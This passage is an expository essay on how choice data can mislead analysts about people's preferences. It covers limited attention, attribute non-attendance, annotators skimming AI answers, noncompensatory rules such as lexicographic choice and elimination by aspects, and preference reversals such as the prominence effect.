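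Masatlioglu and colleagues' main result is that a choice reveals a preference when removing an option the person didn't choose changes the choice. Suppose someone picks oats when bran is also in stock, but picks something else once the bran has sold out. The set of options the person considered must have changed, or they would have picked oats again. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that this can happen only if the person had noticed the bran, so the first choice reveals a preference for oats over bran. They prove that choices reveal only the preferences shown by such reversals and the rankings that follow from chaining them together. Economists usually treat these reversals as signs of irrationality, but here they are the only evidence of preference, so perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences.

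They also describe a supermarket where this result contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. Here is a version with four cereals. A shopper likes muesli best, then granola, then oats, then bran, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two cereals. The shop puts oats and bran there whenever it has them. Granola and bran come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and muesli goes in the first aisle only if there is still room.

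| In stock | In the first aisle | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|
| Muesli, granola, oats, bran | Oats, bran | Oats |
| Muesli, granola, oats | Granola, oats | Granola |
| Muesli, granola | Muesli, granola | Muesli |
| Granola, bran | Bran | Bran |

The shopper never buys granola when bran is in stock, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks bran higher. But the shopper switches from oats to granola when the bran sells out, and from granola to muesli when the oats sell out. The first switch shows that the shopper prefers oats to bran, and the second that they prefer granola to oats, so they must prefer granola to bran. Bernheim and Rangel could set these choices aside because the shopper didn't know what was in stock, but the analyst would then have to find out what the shopper saw in the aisles.

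The same reasoning applies to decoys. Someone may choose A over B, but choose B when the menu also includes a decoy that resembles B. They may prefer B but notice it only when the decoy draws attention to it, in which case the choice made with the decoy is the better guide to their preference. Or they may prefer A but overlook it when B and the decoy take up their attention. Under Masatlioglu and colleagues' method, these choices show only that the person prefers B to the decoy.

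The method is hard to use on real data. It treats every choice as deliberate, but a reader who picks A 69 percent of the time will sometimes reverse their choice by chance. Removing unnoticed items from a shelf may well also make people notice more of what remains, which would violate the method's assumption that removing such items doesn't change what people notice.

### Attributes that people ignore

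Researchers can ask people whether they ignored an attribute, or infer it by fitting a model in which some people give the attribute a weight of zero. Either way, this non-attendance looks common. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, cite a review of 32 articles in which an average of 47 percent of respondents attended to every attribute and 30 percent ignored the cost. Yet three quarters of the 70 recent choice experiments that Hindsley and colleagues found in six leading journals don't mention the problem.

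Hindsley and colleagues also reanalysed two surveys. In one, 906 people near Sarasota Bay in Florida chose between leaving the bay as it was and paying a one-off tax for plans to restore wetlands, oyster beds and seagrass. They fitted a model with two groups, one that weighed all the attributes and one that ignored them all, and it put 24 percent of people in the second group. Among the others, the weight on the tax was 50 percent larger than in the ordinary logit model and the weights on the environmental improvements were 20 to 28 percent larger, so willingness to pay was 15 to 20 percent lower. Asking people what they had ignored made no difference to willingness to pay.

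The other survey asked anglers to choose between fishing trips, with mixed results. The model classed 45 percent of the anglers as ignoring every attribute. Willingness to pay for permission to keep more fish rose by 14 to 27 percent for most species but fell by 26 percent for king mackerel. *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance in Three Previously-Published Choice Studies* likewise found no consistent pattern. Ignoring the cost raises willingness to pay and ignoring an improvement lowers it, so the overall effect depends on what people ignored.

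These people may not have ignored anything. Weights of zero and a scale of zero produce the same choices, so the 24 percent might have read every word and then answered at random. When only one weight is zero, people may have overlooked the attribute, skipped it as a deliberate rule, or just not cared about it much. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) examined this with 404 health workers who chose between jobs described by six attributes. The usual model gives everyone who attends to an attribute the same weight, so it tends to class people with small weights as ignoring it. When Arora and colleagues let the weights vary between people, estimated non-attendance fell and the model fitted much better.

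*Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about transport. When the model allowed a flexible distribution of tastes, only waiting time seemed to be ignored, by about 23 percent of the sample. Even that figure may be an artifact of the model, which did not allow anyone to like waiting. The distinction may hardly matter for prediction, since *Investigating the Effect of Attribute Non-Attendance in Different* (2025) reports that adding information about non-attendance did little to improve a model's predictions.

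Surveys can also make people attend to attributes they would otherwise overlook. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) points out that if a survey describes political candidates only by age and gender, respondents will concentrate on those two attributes. Real voters may hardly think about either. The inferred weights would then be right for people who attend to both, but too large for an actual election.

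To separate attention from taste, an analyst could control which attributes people see. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, work out what an analyst could learn from such data. In their model, each attribute has its own probability of getting attention and its own ranking of the options, and people can choose nothing. They compare two ways of combining the attributes. In their example, the first attribute gets attention with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.9. Of the three products, X is best on the first attribute and in the middle on the second, Y is the reverse, and Z is last on both.

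| Rule | X | Y | Z | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Additive | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Under the multiplicative rule, a product benefits only from being the best on an attribute. To get Y's probability, for example, we multiply the 0.9 for the attribute on which Y is best by half of the 0.4 chance that the other attribute goes unnoticed, because Y shares that chance with one other product. The additive rule averages across attributes, so a product also benefits from being second best. This rule can produce the attraction effect without any change in which attributes matter, but it can't produce the compromise effect.

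Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that choices determine both the rankings and the attention probabilities under either rule. The analyst needs to see how people choose when only one attribute is relevant, as when an online shop lets customers filter by delivery time. The attention probability is how often people take a product rather than nothing when it is the only one offered and is described by a single attribute. But people might turn the product down because they don't like it. The model rules this out by assuming that the acceptance rate is the same for every product. That assumption is easy to check but unlikely to hold in a shop.

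### What a robot assumes the person could have done

A system that learns from human behaviour also has to assume which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop has a cheap packet with extra peanuts and an expensive one in flashy packaging, and the person notices only the expensive one and buys it. A robot that assumes the person saw both will infer that the person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

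Freedman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in simulated grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated their best available route, and the robot inferred weights from it with a logit model. The robot's assumed set of routes differed from the real one in five ways. *Regret* is how much worse the robot then performed than a robot given the real set.

| Routes the robot assumed, compared with the person's real options | Did the person have the best route? | Average regret |
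|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Yes | 0.04 |
| More | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| More | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

In every row the median regret was zero, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. When the person had the best route, errors did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each error is as likely as its reverse. The regret from assuming set 1 when the truth is set 2 then cancels the regret from the opposite error. The errors did affect the robot's confidence in its conclusions, which was too high when it assumed too few routes and too low when it assumed too many.

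The maximum regret in the last row is 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above. Suppose both of the person's routes are long and cross a lot of lava, and the person picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the other bad route and adds several good ones, the person seems to have chosen the worst route available. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, so both weights have the wrong sign.

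Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. That helps if the person saw the best option, but the peanut shopper did not, and the robot's mistake was to assume too many options. In the bookstore experiment, the price weight fell by more than two thirds when students were assumed to have seen all ten products. The simulations also drew the sets at random, whereas shoppers tend to overlook particular kinds of products, such as those in dull packaging. Designers should probably consider whether people are likely to have missed the best option before they consider the size of the set.

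### Annotators who skim

Annotators who compare two AI answers see both on the screen, so they rarely overlook an option. Unread text is a bigger problem. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured it by blurring the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. They recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people per pair. The annotators kept the mouse on only about 55 percent of the words in the answers for long enough to read them. Some skipping is expected, because readers pass quickly over words like "the", but annotators skipped more towards the end of an answer and more of the answer they rejected.

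De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators recognise a bad answer early and stop reading, which would be sensible. But an annotator could also reject an answer because they never reached its best part. People who disagreed about a pair had read about as much as people who agreed (57 and 58 percent of the words). The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the annotations. Agreement is a weak test of that, because annotators who all skip the last paragraph will miss the same mistake and agree with each other.

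Skimming could make an error's inferred weight too small. Suppose annotators like length, so an extra paragraph adds 0.4 to an answer's total, and a wrong dose subtracts 2. Two answers are the same except that one ends with an extra paragraph containing a wrong dose. Annotators who read to the end choose that answer 17 percent of the time, and those who don't choose it 60 percent of the time. If 30 percent read to the end, it wins 47 percent of the comparisons, and the inferred weight on the wrong dose is −0.52. With that weight, 1.3 extra paragraphs make up for a wrong dose, but with the annotators' actual weight it takes 5.

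A reward model processes the whole answer, including the parts that annotators skipped. If annotators catch errors in the opening sentence and miss errors in the last paragraph, the reward model can learn that late errors matter less, although no annotator believes this. The answers in the experiment averaged only about 136 words, and the researchers had left out the longest pairs, so annotators may skip a larger share of the much longer answers that current AI systems often give. But some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, so people may read more when the text isn't blurred.

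De Langis and colleagues suggest asking annotators comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. A developer could also measure the problem directly by placing the same error near the start of some answers and near the end of others. If the error loses an answer fewer votes when it comes late, and annotators who have had it pointed out to them consider it equally serious in both places, the difference is due to attention.

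## Choosing without trading attributes off

Premise 4 is that the chooser traded attributes off, so that enough of one could make up for a lack of another. Such a rule is *compensatory*, and the weighted sum in the logit model is the standard example. Under a *noncompensatory* rule, an answer that fails on accuracy is rejected, however brief or clear it is. Morris and colleagues found that rules simpler than the full weighted sum are common.

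### Four rules and four answers

Suppose a reader has four AI answers to the same question, each graded from 0 to 5. The reader cares most about accuracy, then clarity, then brevity.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | Lexicographic |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | Elimination by aspects |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | Conjunctive, take-the-best |
| D | 2 | 5 | 5 | Adding up the grades |

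A *lexicographic* rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and uses the next attribute only to break ties. With this rule, the reader picks A for its accuracy and never looks at its poor grades for clarity and brevity.

A *conjunctive* rule sets a minimum for every attribute and accepts only options that meet them all. If every minimum is 3, only C passes. With other minimums, several answers might pass, or none, so people mostly use this rule to shorten a list. A *disjunctive* rule accepts any option that is good enough on at least one attribute.

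The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects* in 1972. The chooser picks a desirable feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option is left. If the reader first requires at least 4 for accuracy, D is eliminated. Requiring at least 4 for clarity then eliminates A and C, leaving B. In Tversky's version, the order is partly random, with important features more likely to come first. With the same cut-off of 4, another order could leave C or D, but never A, because A reaches 4 only on accuracy, where B and C do too.

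Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced *take-the-best* in 1996 as a rule for guessing which of two options is better, such as which of two answers an expert would endorse. The chooser goes through the clues from the most to the least predictive and stops at the first one that separates the options. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) uses a version for graded clues, in which a clue counts only if the options differ on it by more than a threshold. If they have to differ by at least two grades, B beats A on clarity, C beats both A and B on brevity, and D loses to all three on accuracy, so C wins.

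The rules disagree here because the accurate answers tend to be long. If one answer had the best grade on every attribute, almost any sensible rule would pick it.

### One rule, opposite weights

Now suppose a reader decides by accuracy whenever two answers differ on it by at least two grades, and otherwise by brevity. The reader follows this rule nine times out of ten and slips the tenth time. In every pair, one answer is more accurate by one or two grades, and one is briefer by one grade. Half the time, the same answer has both advantages. With a large sample of choices, the logit model gives these weights:

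| Pairs that differ by two grades of accuracy | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Trade-off ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 2.04 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1.07 | 0.20 | 5.3 |
| All | 1.10 | 0 | – |

The reader follows the same rule in every row. But an analyst with the second sample will report that a unit of brevity is worth six units of accuracy, and an analyst with the fourth will report that a unit of accuracy is worth five units of brevity. Reporting the trade-off ratio doesn't help, because the ratio depends on the sample.

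Both analysts' models will also predict well. If each analyst predicts that the reader will choose the answer with the higher total, each will be right about 88 percent of the time on pairs like their own. The reader's slips limit any prediction to 90 percent. If the analysts exchange samples, each will be right only 52 percent of the time.

No model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce this rule exactly, however complicated the model is. Suppose answer X gets 2 for accuracy and 5 for brevity, Y gets 3 and 4, and Z gets 4 and 3. The reader prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because each is briefer than the next, but prefers Z to X because Z is two grades more accurate. The model can match at most two of these three preferences. Tversky described such cycles in 1969 and produced them in some people choosing between gambles, although psychologists have since disputed how common they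 are.

### How often people choose by rule

Real people describe rules much like this one. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 American adults about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each patient's description covered six features, including the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependents and the time on the waiting list. Ten participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other nonlinear way. One put years of life first and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close". Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

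Some participants added up points for each patient. Many said that assigning weights to features best described their approach, but when the interviewers asked for the weights, they could only say which features counted more. Such a participant might fill in a survey about weights without using weights to decide. Twenty interviews can't establish how common each rule is, and people may describe their decisions as tidier than they were. But the quoted reasoning came while participants were deciding between particular patients, so it is better evidence of how they decided than the strategy they later chose from a list.

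People are more likely to use simple rules when they have more options. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) reports a study at MIT in which people sorted 100 descriptions of cars into those they would consider buying, those they wouldn't, and those they weren't sure about. They sorted the first 50 in silence and talked through the rest. Of the participants, 87 percent took less than eight seconds per car, and independent judges concluded that 76 percent used a simple rule. Some of these rules combined several conditions, such as accepting any hybrid that seats five or any sporty car that handles very well.

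Shortlisting cars is only the first stage of buying one, and people may well trade attributes off when they compare the last few. Hauser and colleagues expect people to use simple rules when there are many products, many features or little time, and to weigh attributes against each other more when there are few options or they have already made a shortlist. In some of the studies they review, the data did not rule out a compensatory model.

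If people change rules as the list grows, the fitted weights should change too. *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes* (Johnson and Meyer, 1984) tested this by having people choose apartments from sets of different sizes, fitting logit models to the choices and analysing what people said as they decided. Both the use of attributes and the fitted weights varied with the size of the set, as Johnson and Meyer expected. They also expected the logit model to predict less accurately when people weren't using a weighted sum, but the results did not support this. Someone who looked only at predictive accuracy would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the weights were changing.

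The same behaviour can look like noise or like a change of rule, depending on the model. Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, measured the complexity of a survey question by its entropy, which is highest when there are many options and people are about equally likely to choose each one. They then fitted a model in which respondents could switch between sets of weights as the questions became harder or as the survey went on. As complexity rose, the weights shifted towards a pattern that suggested a simpler rule. Their earlier work, on products from orange juice to campsites, had concluded that complexity made choices noisier without changing the weights. The newer model is more flexible, but the researchers still had to infer a person's rule from the weights, so someone who seems to choose by brand alone may be using a shortcut or may care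 only about the brand.

A fairer test is to fit a rule and a weighted sum to the same people and see which predicts better. Anja Dieckmann and colleagues did this in 2009, in an online study where people rated and ranked products. On answers not used for fitting, the weighted sum predicted better overall than a lexicographic rule, but the lexicographic rule predicted better for a considerable minority of people. The lexicographic rule also did better with rankings than with ratings. These results are a good reason not to replace every logit model with a rule, but they don't show that the people the weighted sum predicted well were trading attributes off.

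### Why a weighted sum predicts rule-based choices

A weighted sum can imitate other decision rules. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that linear models predict well in many settings even when the weights are crude. The main requirement is that more of each attribute is always better, or always worse. Louviere and Meyer (2012), in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices*, accept this as a defence of using linear models for prediction, but argue that it doesn't justify interpreting the weights.

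They illustrate the difference with 15 invented customers who each say yes or no to 16 pizzas. The pizzas differ in brand, price, crust and number of toppings, and each customer follows a fixed rule, such as saying yes if the price is low and the crust is thin. Someone whose rule requires a thin crust will not accept a thick one at any discount. A logit model fitted to all 240 answers looks excellent, because it explains 73 percent of the variation in how often customers accept each pizza and every weight has a sensible sign. Many analysts would stop there and report how much extra customers will pay for more toppings, even though none of the 15 trades toppings against price.

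Louviere and Meyer detected the problem when they found that the model's errors were related to the pizzas' attributes. One remedy is to add *interactions*, which let the effect of one attribute depend on another. For example, a customer might accept a pizza only if it passes two independent cut-offs that vary a little from day to day. The chance of acceptance is then the product of the chances of passing each cut-off. If each chance rises in a straight line with its attribute, this product contains the two attributes multiplied together, which a plain weighted sum leaves out. Adding interactions between pairs of attributes improved the fit for the 15 customers, but the errors were still systematic, because different customers needed different interactions.

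A person who seems to have learned a set of weights may instead be comparing each new case with similar ones they remember. Louviere and Meyer describe an experiment in which people predicted the strength of unfamiliar copper alloys and were told the right answer after each prediction. They became good at it, as if they had worked out a formula for how much each attribute contributed. But a group who thought aloud gave no sign of using such a formula. They seemed to compare each alloy with the most similar one they had already seen. The weights in a model of their predictions would therefore depend partly on which alloys they had seen.

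#### When good options have bad drawbacks

Linear models are worst at predicting the choices these rules produce when options that are strong on one attribute are weak on another. If accurate answers are also clear and brief, all the rules above tend to lead to the same answer, and a model with almost any positive weights will predict it. If the accurate answers are long, as in the table of four answers, the choice depends on the rule. Louviere and Meyer cite studies, including work by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose from the late 1980s, for the conclusion that a linear model mimics many noncompensatory rules unless the attributes are strongly negatively correlated. Shoppers often face such correlations, because products that are both worse and more expensive than a rival tend to disappear from the market.

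It's less clear what people do when attributes conflict. Bettman and colleagues, in *Correlation, Conflict, and Choice* (1993), predicted that the more attributes conflict, the more people will use most of the information and make trade-offs. If that's right, people weigh attributes against each other most in the cases where a linear model would otherwise fail. But Swait and Adamowicz mention the opposite possibility, that people find such conflicts unpleasant and use a simpler rule to avoid them. Hauser and colleagues expect more trade-offs when the list is short, so both could happen.

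*Regions of rationality* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compares simple rules with linear models mathematically and in simulations. Sensible models agreed more often than one might expect, but still disagreed in 8 to 30 percent of the cases examined. The choice of rule mattered more when the attributes were only weakly correlated. A company forecasting total sales might tolerate an error in one choice out of ten, but someone who wants to know whether buyers would give up safety for a lower price can't, because the choices on which the models disagree are often the ones that would show whether they would.

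### An exact fit with the weights reversed

Sometimes the weights are wrong even about which attribute matters more. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that this can happen without any noise. They consider an evaluator who gives an overall rating to items that either meet or fail each of two criteria. An analyst then fits a weighted sum of the two criteria by *least squares*, which minimises the squared errors. Here is the example from their proof:

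| Criteria the item meets | Evaluator's rating | Appears in the sample? | Rating from the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| First only | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Second only | 0 | No | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The first criterion matters more. Meeting it raises an item's rating by 0.25 if the item fails the second criterion and by 1 if the item meets the second. Meeting the second criterion adds nothing if the item fails the first and 0.75 if it meets the first. But the fitted weights are 0.25 for the first criterion and 0.75 for the second. This is because the sample shows the effect of the first criterion only on items that fail the second, and the effect of the second only on items that meet the first.

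The model fits every rating in the sample exactly, so a test on more items of the same kinds would find no errors. If all four kinds of item were equally common, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.25, which is the right order, but the model would be wrong by 0.25 on three of the four kinds. In this example, the model that fits perfectly is more misleading about what the evaluator values.

Kitch and Shah also show that an unbalanced sample can produce different weights for criteria that the evaluator treats identically. Suppose an evaluator uses a conjunctive rule, rating items 1 if they meet both criteria and 0 otherwise. If 100 items meet both, 100 meet only the first and 20 meet only the second, the fitted weights are 0.14 for the first criterion and 0.71 for the second. Items that meet only one criterion are rated 0, which lowers that criterion's fitted weight, and five times as many items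 meet only the first.

The theorem is about overall ratings instead of choices, and about a weighted sum with no constant term, although adding one would not change the first example. It proves only that reversals are possible. Kitch and Shah point out that one could have reversed the conclusion of a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues, which compared how different kinds of experts weigh novelty and feasibility, but they don't show that it did. Researchers who design their own questions can avoid the worst of the problem by including every combination, but those who rely on existing reviews or votes are limited to the combinations that occur.

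#### Letting the effect of a criterion vary

Kitch and Shah's alternative assumes only that a higher grade on a criterion never lowers the evaluator's overall rating. Among all functions that satisfy this, their method looks for one that fits the ratings well and stays fairly close to a weighted sum. It tries various penalties for departing from a weighted sum and keeps the one that best predicts ratings held back from the fitting. The method can therefore choose a weighted sum if that is correct.

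In simulations where the overall rating was a weighted sum of the criteria, the method was about as accurate as linear regression. When the overall rating depended only on the weakest criterion, after adjusting for importance, linear regression's average error with 1,000 ratings was over 13 times the method's.

Kitch and Shah then applied the method to hundreds of thousands of Tripadvisor hotel reviews, in which travellers grade six criteria, such as service and cleanliness, and give an overall score. It reduced the error in predicting overall scores by only 8 to 12 percent compared with linear regression. But most of that error arises because travellers who give the same six grades give different overall scores, and no function of the grades can predict those differences. When Kitch and Shah subtracted an estimate of this unavoidable error, the method reduced the rest by 54 to 69 percent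 compared with linear regression. Two models can therefore predict scores about equally well but differ a lot in how well they describe what travellers value. For a hotel with three stars on everything else, raising service from one star to two changed the overall score a lot, while raising it from four to five barely changed it.

By contrast, peer reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, gave a criterion more weight when the paper's other grades were higher. In 75,859 reviews from 2026, an extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were graded 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were graded 3 or 4. A simple weighted sum predicted held-out reviews worse than every other setting that Kitch and Shah tried. No single weight could therefore describe how much a better presentation grade raises these reviewers' overall ratings.

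The method works only if someone has graded each criterion, and it would not suit an attribute like length, which readers may like up to a point and then dislike. It describes reviewers as a group, so a curve could be an average of people with different cut-offs. It also gives each item one overall rating, so it can't represent a reader who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

### Dealbreakers and shortcuts

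People use noncompensatory rules for at least two reasons, and errors in the weights have different consequences in each case. One reason is that a rule can express a value. One participant in the kidney study treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter because the suffering seemed enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. This person has no weight per dependent, so measuring more precisely would not help. A model that assigns one will favour a patient with four children over a patient with two, for a reason the participant rejected.

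A dealbreaker is the clearest case. Suppose readers refuse any medical answer with a wrong dose, but slip 5 percent of the time. Between two otherwise identical answers, they choose the one with the correct dose 95 percent of the time, so a logit model gives the wrong dose a weight of −2.9. If an extra paragraph is worth 0.4, as in the earlier example of annotators who skim, the model predicts that most readers will choose the answer with the wrong dose if it has eight extra paragraphs, though no reader would agree to that exchange. A reader who says "I would never accept a wrong dose" has described the choices better than the weights do, although a survey of stated importance would have recorded only a high number.

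Other rules save effort. Another participant found one pair of patients so hard to compare that, "in a spot of indecisiveness", they went with the years of life gained. Hogarth and Karelaia note that people find trade-offs difficult intellectually and emotionally. Shortcuts are often sensible. Hauser and colleagues argue that the best of five or six reasonable cars is nearly as good as the best of 350, and much easier to find. But a choice made with such a rule may itself misrepresent the person's preferences, since someone who shortlists by one attribute may discard an option they would have preferred after a proper comparison.

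A shortcut can hide what a buyer values. In 2008, Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a study of car dependability, yet almost two thirds of Californians rejected cars from its maker, General Motors, without evaluating them. Some may have disliked the company, but others may have cared a great deal about dependability and used the brand to guess at it. A model of their purchases would give a large weight to the brand and could give a small one to dependability, even though they wanted it.

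A researcher can test whether a rule is a dealbreaker or a shortcut by making comparison easier, for example by offering fewer options, allowing more time or pointing out what the person has ruled out, and then seeing whether the person keeps to the rule. The wrong dose is probably a dealbreaker for someone who still rejects the answer after seeing everything else it offers, while someone who reconsiders the Buick was probably saving effort. The test isn't conclusive, because a person may keep to a rule to avoid a painful comparison, and discussion can change views as well as reveal them. Four of the 20 participants in the kidney study changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that patients' future working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life.

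## How the question is asked

Premise 5 is that the analyst would have inferred the same weights by asking in another way. Decision theorists call this *procedure invariance*. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compares it to weighing objects. If a pan balance shows that one object is heavier than another, we expect any other sound method to give the same result. Similarly, someone who prefers one option to another should show that preference whether they choose between the two, rate each one or name a price for each.

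### The prominence effect

In their best-known problem, about 600 people die in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and the transport ministry is considering two safety programs:

| | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Program X | 500 | $55 million |
| Program Y | 570 | $12 million |

Program X costs $55 million and Program Y costs $12 million, but X saves 70 more people, at about $614,000 for each extra life. When people chose between the programs, about 67 percent picked X. Other people saw the same information with one of the costs missing and filled in the amount that would make the two programs equally attractive, a task called *matching*. Someone who writes $40 million for X would pay only $28 million more to save the 70 people, so we can infer that they would prefer Y if X cost $55 million. By this measure, only about 4 percent of people favoured X.

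An analyst would report that most people value a life at more than $614,000 if given only the choices, but that hardly anyone does if given only the matching answers. The two results differ by 3.9 in log-odds, over eight times the shift in the invented decoy example.

This is the *prominence effect*: the attribute people consider more important counts for more in choice than in matching. Reporting a trade-off ratio doesn't remove the effect, because it raises one weight relative to the other. Suppose a reader cares most about accuracy. The reader's choices might imply that one unit of accuracy is worth three units of brevity, as in the first worked example. But if we asked how much briefer answer B would have to be to equal answer A, the reader might say two units.

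Even in choice, people don't always follow the attribute they call most important. *Preference Construction under Prominence* (Evangelidis, 2015) studied donations after natural disasters. People thought the number of survivors in need should matter more than the number of dead, since survivors receive the aid. But the amount they allocated depended on the number of dead, because they considered that figure more reliable. An analyst would infer from these allocations a large weight on deaths and almost none on survivors, but would be wrong to conclude that donors don't care about survivors. Evangelidis also found that the important attribute had less influence when the options included a decoy or a compromise.

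### Why choosing and matching disagree

One explanation, the *strategy compatibility* account, is that different tasks invite different strategies. A choice needs only a qualitative answer, and "X saves more lives" is enough to produce one. Matching needs a number, so people have to work with the quantities. Fischer and Hawkins tested this account in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, using more ways of asking. People favoured the option that was better on the important attribute most often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option. They favoured it least often when they matched or gave a monetary value, and ratings fell in between.

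Fischer and Hawkins also considered *scale compatibility*, the idea that an attribute counts for more when people answer in its units. Someone who has to answer with a sum of money, for example, may pay more attention to cost. They found that this effect was much weaker than the prominence effect in choices without risk. Their results also suggest that asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, instead of which one they prefer, will not remove the prominence effect.

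The second explanation, the task-goal account, was proposed by Fischer and colleagues in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999). It holds that people give the important attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. The two explanations make different predictions when an analyst finds someone's point of indifference through a series of choices, for example by raising the cost of Program X until the person switches to Y. Strategy compatibility suggests that lives should weigh heavily, because each answer is a choice. The task-goal account suggests that lives should weigh less, because the purpose is to find where the programs are equal. Fischer and colleagues ran three studies that included this method and concluded that the results strongly supported the task-goal account and cast doubt on its rivals.

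Which method to trust depends on which explanation is right. If strategy compatibility is right, many people who choose Program X never consider what they are paying per life, and matching is a better guide to the trade-off they would accept after thinking about it. If the task-goal account is right, neither method is generally closer to the truth, and the analyst should use the one that resembles the decision the weights are for. A ministry picking one of two programs would use choice, because it needs to tell them apart, and a court setting compensation for an injury would use matching, because it needs an amount that equals the loss.

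Some of the people who chose Program X may also have been acting on a principle, that a government shouldn't let 70 people die to save money. For them matching is the worse method, because they have to name a price that they don't believe exists. Like the readers who would never accept a wrong dose, they have a rule, and the number they write down when pressed may not mean much. So a gap between the two methods could come from a shortcut in choosing or a forced answer in matching, and the analyst would have to ask people their reasons to find out which.

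### Judging options together or separately

The method of asking can change a preference even when people answer in the same units. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary and say how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw both dictionaries and others saw only one.

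| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| People who saw one | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who saw one dictionary therefore judged it mainly by its cover. People who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, so the cover mattered less to them.

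For a dictionary, seeing both options seems clearly better, since its usefulness depends on the number of entries. But comparison can exaggerate differences that won't matter later. A shopper may pay extra for the sharper of two televisions in a shop and then watch it for years without another screen beside it. For AI answers, showing one or showing two could be better. An annotator who sees only one answer may not realise that it left out a side effect, which a second answer would have revealed. But most users read a single answer, and a slightly warmer tone that wins comparisons may make no difference to them.

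### Are there preferences to measure?

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, drew the more radical conclusion from these reversals that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of recalling ones they already have. On this view, the people in the highway study had no price for a life stored in memory, and they put together an answer from whichever of their beliefs and feelings the question brought to mind. If so, there was no correct weight on lives for either method to find, and Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist at all if different methods rank the options differently.

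Many preferences don't depend on the method. If Program X saved more lives *and* cost less, people would favour it however they were asked. Slovic claims only that people often construct their preferences when asked, which is most plausible when the attributes conflict and the task is unfamiliar. The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people in unfamiliar tasks are still discovering what they want, and that their choices become consistent with practice and feedback. His argument supports weights inferred from a commuter's hundredth journey better than weights inferred from a survey about road deaths. It also gives little support to weights inferred from annotators' choices, because annotators get plenty of practice at comparing answers but rarely find out whether the answer they picked would have served them well.

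A reversal also doesn't prove that the underlying values changed. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people rate how attractive gambles were and name a buying price for each. People ranked the gambles differently in the two tasks, but changing the mix of gambles in the experiment barely affected the rankings. The results fitted a theory in which people value chances and prizes the same way in both tasks but combine them differently, roughly by adding for ratings and multiplying for prices. They didn't fit the theory of Tversky and colleagues, in which the method changes the weights.

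This example, with invented numbers, shows how that could produce a reversal. The person's rating gives 10 points for a certain win, proportionally fewer for a less likely one, and one point for every $10 of prize.

| Gamble | Rating (adding) | Price (multiplying) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $10 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0.9 × $10 = $9 |
| 20% chance of $60 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 0.2 × $60 = $12 |

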